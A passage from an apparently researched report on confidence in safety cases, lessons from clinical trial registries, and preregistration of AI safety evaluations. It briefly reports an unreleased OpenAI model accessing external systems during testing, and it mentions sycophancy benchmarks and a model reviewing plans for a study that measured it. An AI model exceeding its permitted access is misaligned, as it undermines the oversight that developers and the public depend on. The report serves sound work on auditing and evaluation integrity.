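|---|---|
| No two are ever false at the same time | 0% |
| Independent | 36% |
| A shared assumption, with a 3% chance of failing, would make them all false; other doubts are independent | 64% |
| All true or all false together | 95% |

If a safety argument makes twenty independent claims, a reviewer needs about 99.7% confidence in each to be 95% confident in all of them. If the claims share an assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, the same confidence in each claim gives a higher chance that all twenty are true. But an error in that assumption could make all twenty false.

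In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) choose a formula for calculating confidence in an argument according to why it has several subclaims. For three subclaims with confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%, the formulas give widely different results.

| Role of the three subclaims | Method | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
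| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Different checks on the same claim, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The average measures how much of the total concern the evidence has dealt with. Twenty equally important hazards at 95% each would score 95% by this method, but the chance that all twenty claims are true is 36% if they are independent. A gate that requires every claim to be true should use the lower number.

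In another of their examples, adding a second method lowers confidence. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%, so together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90% confidence that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, which gives about 90%, less than testing alone. If the second method at worst adds nothing, the answer should be about 99%.

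*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an AI example in which the top claim is that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. This requires monitoring to detect new cyberattacks within a day (48% confidence), staff to update the safety case within five days (81%), and the developer to take the system offline within another day (56%). Multiplying these confidences gives about 22% for the top claim. Adding the doubts instead gives a total above 100%, which leaves zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplying is right here because the estimates for the later steps are conditional on the earlier ones having worked.

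Such numbers are most useful for finding weak points. Even perfect detection would raise the total only to 45%, so the developer would also need a faster way to take the system offline. Using the numbers as a precise pass mark is risky. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods for quantifying confidence and found that small changes to each method's original examples produced implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby believe their new method avoids these problems.

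### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod review

In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

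Critics argue that a team whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and that a neat diagram can make weak evidence look better. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

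Feakins and colleagues reply that a rubber-stamp document, which they call "paper safety", is a safety case done badly. A good one starts with a search for hazards, influences the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

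The textbook describes good practice well, but it doesn't show that good practice is common. A company with a launch date still has the incentives that Haddon-Cave worried about.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, more specifically, that developers deliberately look for defeaters and investigate them vigorously. Developers can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. This seems helpful, but a developer could still record only easy doubts and declare them answered. Outsiders should probably write some of the defeaters, and someone other than the developer should decide when an important one has been answered.

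### Safety cases for AI models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues object that, in much of this work, the argument is that a finished model is safe because tests didn't find a problem. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test planes don't crash.

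AI developers may be unable to make the same kind of argument. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that traditional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would put less trust in the model and more in simpler systems that guard it. For Model X, this might mean gathering stronger evidence about the account limit and relying less on the 2% success rate.

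Habli and colleagues proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument in 2025. It considers an AI system's safety alongside ethical issues such as privacy and fairness, connects the social and technical evidence, and builds on established safety practice. Claim records could supply some of the evidence, but people would still have to decide how much privacy a society should give up for more safety.

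Other researchers offer templates, which are partly completed arguments that developers fill in for their own systems. *A Structured Approach* combines templates with lists of claim types, argument types and seven families of evidence, from experiments to expert judgment. The categories overlap on purpose, so two developers could reasonably label the same claim differently. A regulator that searched records by claim type might miss relevant claims.

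Templates can also spread mistakes. Feakins and colleagues found a template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument to connect them. Software could easily catch this fault by requiring an argument between every claim and its evidence, but it couldn't assess whether the argument a developer then added was any good.

*A Structured Approach* also proposes linking claims to live metrics. A builder program would add new test and monitoring results to the safety case, a validator would help government or accredited reviewers check it, and a registry would keep the approved versions. For Model X, software could monitor how many people appear to have several accounts and mark subclaim 2 and the top claim as unsupported if the number passed a limit.

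Live metrics could catch changes that a yearly review would miss, but they can also mislead. If attackers learn to hide their extra accounts, the software will detect fewer of them and the claim will look stronger. The safety case would need another claim about how many such accounts the software misses, and the developer could test it by creating hidden accounts and counting how many the software finds.

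## Two decades of evidence from clinical trial registries

Safety-case notations have had few tests, but researchers have studied clinical trial registries for about twenty years. A registry entry is the closest existing equivalent of a public claim record, and anyone can compare it with the trial's later publications. The evidence suggests that these entries make misreporting much easier to find, but that journals and regulators often do little when someone finds it.

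### What researchers enter and when

The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, the world's largest clinical trial registry. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that it listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024. Each entry has one "responsible party", usually the sponsor, which is the organization or person that initiated the trial.

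At the start, the sponsor enters the trial's purpose, design, locations, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the main measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the number of deaths within five years. Secondary outcomes are other effects the researchers plan to measure.

Researchers may change an entry, often for good reasons, but the registry keeps the earlier versions with their dates. A reader can therefore see whether researchers introduced a new primary outcome before the first patient enrolled or after the last one finished the trial.

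When the trial ends, the sponsor adds tables of results to the same record. If US reporting law covers the trial, the results are usually due one year after the primary completion date, which is when researchers examine the last participant for the primary outcome.

The registry's software flags missing or inconsistent entries, and library staff then review the record and send it back if they see apparent errors. These checks are much like checking the form of a claim record. They can catch a trial that reports more deaths than participants, but staff can't confirm that the reported number of deaths is correct because they don't have the patients' files.

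### From a journal rule to a federal law

A 1997 US law created the registry for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. The rule took effect in 2005 and gave researchers who wanted to publish in a leading journal a strong reason to register.

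The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 added a duty to report results, but people disagreed for years about which trials it covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of these questions, and the first results under it were due a year later. The rule also confirmed that the FDA, the US drug regulator, could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day. In 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

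The 2017 rule tied its criteria to specific registry fields, so software could determine for most trials whether the law applied. A regulator of AI claims could avoid a decade of argument by doing the same from the start.

### Fewer successes in large heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and blood vessel disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

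Registration could have this effect by limiting researchers' freedom to choose their main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a false benefit. They have about a 40% chance of seeing a false benefit on at least one. Without a public record of their plan, they can present that outcome as the one they had planned to test.

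Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have announced a success, close to the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. About the same share of trials used placebos in both periods (60% and 64%), so a shift to stronger comparison treatments is unlikely to explain the difference. Industry support doesn't fit either, because it should make positive results more likely, and 23 of the 25 later trials had it. Improvements in ordinary heart care are harder to rule out, since a new treatment has less room to help patients who are already doing well. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators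 had initiated most of the earlier ones.

Earlier trials also more often used indirect outcomes, such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can usually improve more easily than survival. A rough sort of the primary outcomes listed in the paper shows how much this matters.

| Primary outcome | Benefit, published before 2000 | Benefit, published 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
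| Indirect measures | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The change in outcomes explains little of the drop, because successes also became rare among trials that counted deaths and other events.

Timing is a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether a trial had registered before publication, but a trial can do that years after it starts. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so most of them probably registered partway through. A written protocol may well have fixed their outcomes, but registration can't have done so at the outset.

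Large trials also tend to find no significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) examined 120 very large trials across medicine, and 33 (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. This is well above the 8% for the later heart trials but far below the 57% for the early ones, so the early trials may be the more unusual group.

Kaplan and Irvin write that their study can't show causation. Registration probably contributed to the drop, but every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so these data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. The study is a good reason to make developers name their metric in advance, but it doesn't reliably predict how many AI safety claims would fail as a result.

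### Outcome switching in leading journals

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those registered, without saying so. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for it in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, with the outcomes listed in the registry's archive just before the start.

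Thirteen of the 67 trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome. Across all the trials, authors correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them. The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journals a correction letter for each of these trials.

The problem is less serious than the figure of 58 out of 67 suggests. The team applied CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change outcomes if they disclose the change. Under that standard, one missing secondary outcome is enough for a letter, even if it would not affect how anyone treats patients. A 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite is more informative about bias. In the median study it covered, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that checked whether switching favored significant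 results, it did so in half the trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter. Its editors wrote that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although CONSORT listed the journal as a supporter. They also argued that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors considered registry errors mainly a matter for the people who run the registry. Editors at *Annals* preferred protocols to registry entries, but none of the five *Annals*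 trials had a public protocol from before the trial started.

The *BMJ* made the only formal correction to a trial's outcome reporting. The discrepancies remained in the other 57 articles, though readers of some journals could find the letters.

Much of the checking was slow because outcomes are free text. In one hepatitis C trial, a registered outcome was whether the virus was undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The journal's editors insisted that the article reported this outcome and pointed to a table of "week 4" results, but those were from the fourth week of treatment. If the registry and the article both gave the number of weeks and the event they count from in separate fields, software could spot the mismatch immediately.

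Structured fields wouldn't have solved every problem. For another trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol. A program could report that the three disagree, but a person would have to decide which one binds the researchers. This supports the rule that each claim record should have a single authoritative version.

### Results that sponsors never post

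It is much easier to check whether a sponsor has posted results. For *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole registry and used software to find the 4,209 trials that were due to report under the 2017 rule by September 2019. By then, sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of these trials (63.8%) and had done so on time for 1,722 (40.9%).

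These figures cover only results in the registry, so results from some of the missing trials may have appeared in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that, of 1,091 trials that finished their main measurements between 2014 and 2017, 46% had results in a registry, but 81% had results reported somewhere within five years. Only 64% were registered before they started, a decade after the journal editors' rule.

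Companies reported results on time more often than universities did. DeVito and colleagues found that industry sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting on time as sponsors outside industry and government. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. Experience also helped, with sponsors that had the most registered trials having about twelve times the odds of the smallest sponsors. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports a similar gap in France, where registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 and 21% of public-sector ones.

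Much of the non-reporting therefore looks like neglect rather than concealment. Academic researchers gain little from writing up a treatment that failed, and a small sponsor may have nobody whose job is to file the results. Concealment probably plays some part too, since industry sponsors were more likely than others to leave a trial unreported once it was overdue.

The 2026 figures are better, but it is unclear by how much. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. In 2019, DeVito and colleagues had found 36.2% missing. Part of the improvement may be because sponsors of older trials have had more years to report late, and neither new figure shows how many reported on time.

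The gap between 29.6% and 21.5% also shows that it is still hard to compute which trials have a duty to report. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames a badly written law that forces the FDA to examine individual files to decide which trials are covered. Some of the information needed is also commercially confidential, so DeVito and colleagues left out trials whose status depended on it. A schema for AI claims should put the information that determines coverage in public fields, even if the evidence has to stay private.

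### Many reminders and no fines

The FDA's formal process begins with a pre-notice, in which the agency asks the sponsor to fix the problem voluntarily. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a notice of noncompliance, and it may fine the sponsor if it doesn't take adequate action within 30 days.

FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2026 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page also listed eight formal notices and no fines. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

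The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to do more. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 overdue trials that probably fell under the law. Structured data let the agency find the recipients by searching the registry instead of opening thousands of files. TranspariMED, which had suggested the approach, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, but nobody has yet published a count.

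In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026). European regulators also began enforcing their own disclosure rules in 2026 (GMJ News, *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*, 2026).

### The effects of registration, exposure and penalties

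Registration alone evidently doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes, since COMPare still found switching in trials published ten years after the journals began requiring registration. But it does give outsiders a record to check the published outcomes against. The COMPare team had to rely on the registry for 38 of the 67 trials, because these had no public protocol from before the trial began.

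A legal duty to report results seems to help even when nobody is fined. In the study of thirty UK universities, about 90% of due trials had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov in October 2020, and US law covered almost none of those trials. Among trials the law did cover, 36% had no results in 2019. This comparison is rough, because British researchers had less reason to use an American registry and may have reported elsewhere.

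Exposure by outsiders has had mixed results. COMPare's 58 letters led to one formal correction. DeVito and colleagues built a public website, now the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which tracks overdue trials and ranks sponsors. But the on-time reporting rate had leveled off by July 2018 and stayed flat for the next 14 months, even while the tracker was online. Pressure from within an organization may work better. In *2557 Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, Patton, Basaca and Brown (2018) describe a large improvement at Stanford's medical school over 17 months, after it began sending department chairs regular compliance reports. Stanford set up a central office at the same time, so the reports may not explain all of the improvement.

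DeVito and colleagues think fines would improve compliance, which is plausible but untested because the FDA has never imposed one. The strongest penalty routinely applied is journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials, which Goldacre and colleagues call the key driver of registration.

The journals enforced that rule far more consistently than their commitments on outcomes, probably partly because it is quicker to check. An editor can look up a registration number in a minute, while a full comparison of outcomes can take most of a day. This difference is the best argument in the medical evidence for machine-checkable records. The FDA's history is a reason not to rely on that argument too heavily, though. Software has been able to list overdue trials since 2018, but the agency still hasn't fined any of their sponsors.

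Several of these studies come from one Oxford group led by Ben Goldacre, who has campaigned for trial transparency. However, their data are public, and the FDA's estimate of missing results is higher than the independent tracker's.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference between a clinical trial and an AI evaluation is that the evaluation is much easier to hide. The later heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample took a median of eight years from first funding to publication, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. An ethics committee has to approve such a trial before hospitals recruit patients, and hundreds of people know that it exists. A few engineers at an AI company can run 500 attempts against a simulated network in an afternoon and, if they dislike the result, run them again without anyone outside the company knowing.

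This weakens preregistration, because a developer may have already tried the test in private before registering its plan. It also makes missing results impossible to count. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 trials without results only because sponsors had registered those trials. There is no comparable list of the safety evaluations that AI developers have run.

AI models also change much faster than drugs. Sponsors in the 2019 study took a median of 424 days to submit results. A developer might replace its model several times in that period, so even accurate results submitted under a one-year deadline would describe models that few people still use.

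| Registry feature | Use for AI claim records | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dated entry before the test | Partly carries over | An outside party holds the entry, and the developer declares earlier runs of the same test |
| Public history of edits | Carries over | None |
| Named responsible party | Carries over | None |
| Checks for errors by software and staff | Carry over | Software could also compare results with thresholds |
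| Results due whatever they show | Carries over | The deadline falls before release instead of a year after the test |
| Ethics approval before the start | Mostly doesn't carry over | An outside tester or regulator controls access to the official test |
| Journals that refuse unregistered work | Mostly doesn't carry over | Regulators, buyers or insurers refuse to rely on an unregistered claim |

A model's release is the most promising replacement for ethics approval as a point of enforcement, because a developer that can hide a test still can't offer a model to the public in secret. A regulator with its own list of required claims can check for a complete set of records at release, without knowing which tests the developer ran. Medicine's reporting deadline comes at a worse time, after the trial is over and many sponsors have lost interest. An AI developer about to launch a product still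 has a reason to comply, as a researcher does when submitting a paper to a journal.

A release rule would miss some important risks because developers use new models internally before they release them. An unreleased model can cause harm, as one of OpenAI's did when it accessed external systems during testing. A regulator would also need to enforce a rule for internal use, which outsiders can't observe as easily as a release. That rule could require a record before a model gets access to company systems, but checking that the developer followed it would require inside access.

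The role of journals in enforcing registration is harder to replace. The proposed NeurIPS requirement would cover only claims that appear in papers, and most system cards never go through a journal or conference. Large buyers could refuse to accept safety claims that lack a registered record, and insurers could charge more for them. They would have to do this consistently, though, and several of the journal editors in the COMPare study declined to enforce a standard they had endorsed.

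Suspicious results should be easier to check in AI than in medicine, because an auditor with access to the same model could repeat many AI tests within days, while nobody can repeat an eight-year heart trial just to check a result. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available, since a registered result is hard to check without it.

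## Tests of preregistration in AI evaluation

An AI test that takes an afternoon to run is easy to adjust until it gives the answer someone wants. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated how much such adjustments can affect the result of an experiment on anchoring in language models, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Some of the 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis rule showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and report the finding as robust.

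Preregistration records evaluators' choices in advance, which limits their freedom to change them after seeing the results. No study yet seems to compare preregistered AI safety evaluations with similar unregistered ones. The evidence so far consists of a protocol, a software tool, one experiment and a few studies that registered their own plans.

### PREP-Eval

The most complete proposal is a protocol from February 2026 by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. It has six phases.

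| Phase | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals | States the purpose, the criteria for success and the available resources |
| 2. Design | Chooses the tests and specifies the analysis |
| 3. Plan | Writes a project plan and submits it to a time-stamped repository (step 3.2) |
| 4. Data collection | Runs pilot tests, then the full test |
| 5. Analysis | Explores the data, runs the planned analysis and checks its assumptions |
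| 6. Review | Draws conclusions, explains any deviations from the plan and adds the final report to the registration (step 6.4) |

Evaluators may change the plan after registering it, but the registered copy stays the same, so readers can compare the two versions. They can register the plan publicly or share it only with a review board or another trusted party. A team that wants a more detailed record can keep the plan in a version control system such as GitHub, which logs each change.

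The pilot tests come after registration, and the protocol lets evaluators adjust the plan after the pilots and again after a first look at the full data. A developer could therefore move a threshold after seeing results, provided it documented the change. For a claim record, it would be safer to freeze the threshold and the statistical rule at step 3.2 and allow changes only to the rest of the plan.

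An evaluator could also register a study it has already finished. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. This is a weak deterrent for AI developers, who could often make the changes and run the test again. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. This would help readers judge a result, although they would have to trust the researcher's account.

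The project page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, lists six use cases:

- searching for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements
- testing whether AI agents treat each other fairly
- evaluating a customer service agent
- checking the diversity and coverage of a set of test cases
- evaluating models that monitor their own thinking
- choosing between two face recognition systems

Five of the six use cases recast existing studies in the new template, and the sixth is hypothetical. Some go only as far as phase 3. The use cases show that the template fits very different kinds of tests, but they can't show that registration changes results, because the existing studies already had results.

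Preregistration may have practical benefits even without an outside audience. Carro and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

### Timestamps and PRML

PRML is a file format for proving when an evaluator set its criteria. Its developer also makes falsify and counted the thresholds missing from Singapore's case studies. The Manifund appeal describes the four-step process.

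1. Before the test, the evaluator fills in nine fields in a YAML file, the same plain-text format as Model X's record. The layout has to be standardized, because one extra space would change the hash.
2. Software computes the file's hash.
3. An independent authority issues a timestamp for the hash. It doesn't need to see the file, so the plan can stay private. The evaluator can also enter the hash in Rekor, a public log.
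4. After the test, anyone with the file and its receipt can run a checker offline. The answer is "pass", "fail" or "tampered".

The developer says PRML proves only that the criterion was set before the test ran, not that the result is correct. For now, even the claim about order is a little too strong, because a timestamp shows when the file existed but not when the test ran.

The appeal calls the missing piece "execution linkage", a standard way to tie the registered file to evidence from the run. It is the largest item in the project's $30,000 budget, at $13,000. Execution linkage would show which run belongs to which file, but it wouldn't reveal earlier runs that the developer did not disclose.

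Few evaluators seem to use PRML so far. The software exists in four programming languages and connects to several popular testing programs, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. But in late August 2026 the project had no outside funding and no completed paid pilot. The developer has said publicly that the project will go into maintenance mode unless, by February 1, 2027, an organization that relies on evaluations requires a PRML receipt, a paid engagement closes, or a testing framework builds PRML in as an option.

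That test originally had a deadline of December 1, 2026 and required adoption by a testing framework. The developer moved the deadline and added the other ways to pass, then published a correction explaining both changes.

The assurance firm objects that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. This is a good objection when an independent firm runs the test, because a regulator that trusts the firm can accept its signed plan, and a timestamp adds little. Timestamps are more useful when one company sets the criterion, runs the test and publishes the result, as developers often do in system cards.

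### Registering a test for the next model

A preregistration's timestamp is much better evidence if nobody could have run the test before that time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol meant to arrange this for researchers who use language models as instruments, for example to label thousands of documents. Such researchers can p-hack by trying different methods until one gives the result they want.

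Under the protocol, a researcher first settles on a procedure using current models, then registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after registration.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether a configuration (a combination of prompt, format and settings) that produced a false finding on one model did so again on the next. They ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using two tasks with known answers. In the first task, models labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the correct share of AI reviews is 0%. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Neither day should be chosen more than about half the time.

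| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a false finding | At least 3% labeled AI | Second day chosen at least 53% of the time |
| False findings among all valid combinations of model and configuration | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False findings that didn't recur on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
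| Models with a false finding in at least one configuration | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

The figures of 73.9% and 72.7% are shares of the false findings, not of all the tests. They should also be compared with a baseline, because most configurations don't produce a false finding on most models. On the food diaries, a false finding recurred 27% of the time, barely more than the 24% rate across all combinations. On the peer reviews, it recurred 26% of the time, against 12% overall, so configurations that produced a false finding on one model did carry over to others to some extent.

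The last row of the table is stronger evidence for the protocol. A researcher who could try all 11 configurations on a released model would have found a false result on 63% of models for the reviews and 83% for the diaries. If they had to commit to one configuration that worked on the previous model, they would have found a false result only about a quarter of the time. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a method wouldn't have prevented false results, because four of the six newest models still gave one in at least one configuration.

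However, the threshold for a false finding was only 53%, which coin flips on the 100 food diaries would reach about 31% of the time. Only 2 of the 44 false findings reached 59%, the level needed for significance in a standard test on 100 pairs, and neither reached it again on the next model. The diary results therefore mostly concern small fluctuations.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and xAI released Grok 4.20 six days later. Of seven configurations that had produced false findings on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six did not produce them on Grok 4.20. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since all seven cases come from one pair of models. GPT 5.4 also wasn't on the registered list of pilot models, because OpenAI had released it only shortly before. If they had started from GPT 5.3, the latest model on the list,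 the result would have been five out of five, so the departure didn't make the protocol look better.

The protocol performed reasonably well in other checks. It still blocked at least 60% of false findings when researchers chose the configuration most likely to carry over. It detected real effects about as often as a repeat test on the same model would. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. A researcher could privately register many configurations and reveal only the one that worked, but some registries block near-duplicates or make every entry public after a set period.

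The protocol doesn't transfer easily to a safety claim about one particular model. A result from release 4 of Model X can't establish that release 3 is safe. The developer also has access to release 4 long before anyone else, so it may have already run a test that outsiders can't run yet. A developer testing its own successive models most closely resembles the case in which Thomas and colleagues considered one company at a time. The protocol did worst in that case, blocking as few as half of the false findings for some companies, though the samples were small.

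Outside evaluators could still use the idea by registering their tests before the developer gives them access to a new model. Where a language model judges whether answers are harmful, evaluators could also register the scoring instructions and then use the next eligible judge to be released. This is closer to what Thomas and colleagues tested, but a new judge might apply a different standard, which would make scores from before and after the change incomparable.

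### A preregistered study of scaffolding

A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools, review its own work or split a job into parts. Most safety benchmarks test the model without one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models on four safety benchmarks with and without three kinds of scaffold, and analyzed 60,112 responses.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main statistical test, the scoring rules and a margin of 2 percentage points, within which a scaffold's effect would count as practically zero. Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. Without the margin, an author could have presented the same result as a warning or as reassurance. The third scaffold, which splits a question into parts and sends each to the model separately,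 lowered the share by 7.3 points. Because the predictions were registered, readers can also see that only one of the four specific predictions about individual benchmarks came true.

The paper includes a log of nine actual or possible departures from the study's plan. In four cases, the final version followed the plan. The other five were either departures or choices that the plan had left open.

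| Item | Registered | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Main statistical model | Mixed model with a separate effect for each test case | Logistic regression with errors adjusted for repeated use of each case |
| AI models | Five | Six |
| Maximum output | 1,024 tokens without a scaffold, 2,048 with one | 1,024 for all, by mistake |
| Alternative analyses | About 1,000 to 2,000 | 18 main and 384 exploratory |
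| Length of context | Not specified | Short only in the main analysis |

Gringras discloses the most instructive mistake elsewhere in the paper, not in this log. The plan included 500 questions meant to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but they were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism. Gringras replaced them after early data collection, registered the new questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control. A timestamp on the original plan would have been valid despite the mistake, but someone who read a few of the questions would probably have noticed it.

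Scoring also strongly affected the results. For the benchmark that tests whether models refuse the right requests, the registered scorer was another language model. A simpler rule that looked for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In a separate check of commercial scaffolds, a bug in the code that read the answers produced a false gap of 48 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw responses.

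The 7.3-point drop was hard to interpret because the scaffold that splits questions usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing the parts on. Gringras therefore ran a follow-up using matched questions with and without the options. Without them, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on a bias benchmark and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so these gaps don't show that the models behaved more safely. But they do suggest that part of the scaffold's effect came from changing the test rather than the model's behavior. The registered analysis established that the score fell, but a likely reason emerged only from the follow-up, which Gringras had designed before collecting its data but hadn't preregistered.

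The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A claim record should therefore name the exact scaffold in its scope. Gringras worked alone and built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, but the results still showed a drop of 5.6 points when Opus was excluded.

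*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a set of studies on how well AI models find errors in code and scientific work, used preregistration more widely. Almost every study that called a model had a registered plan with a stopping rule and conditions for abandoning the study. The paper discloses two exceptions, one of them an amendment made after two pilot readings it was supposed to govern. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the plans and was also one of the models being measured, so preregistration evidently did not ensure independent review.

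### Official guidance on fixing criteria in advance

Governments have begun to recommend parts of this, though only as voluntary guidance. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft guide, AI 800-2. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft. According to the Manifund appeal, the draft explicitly compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. Comments closed on March 31, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

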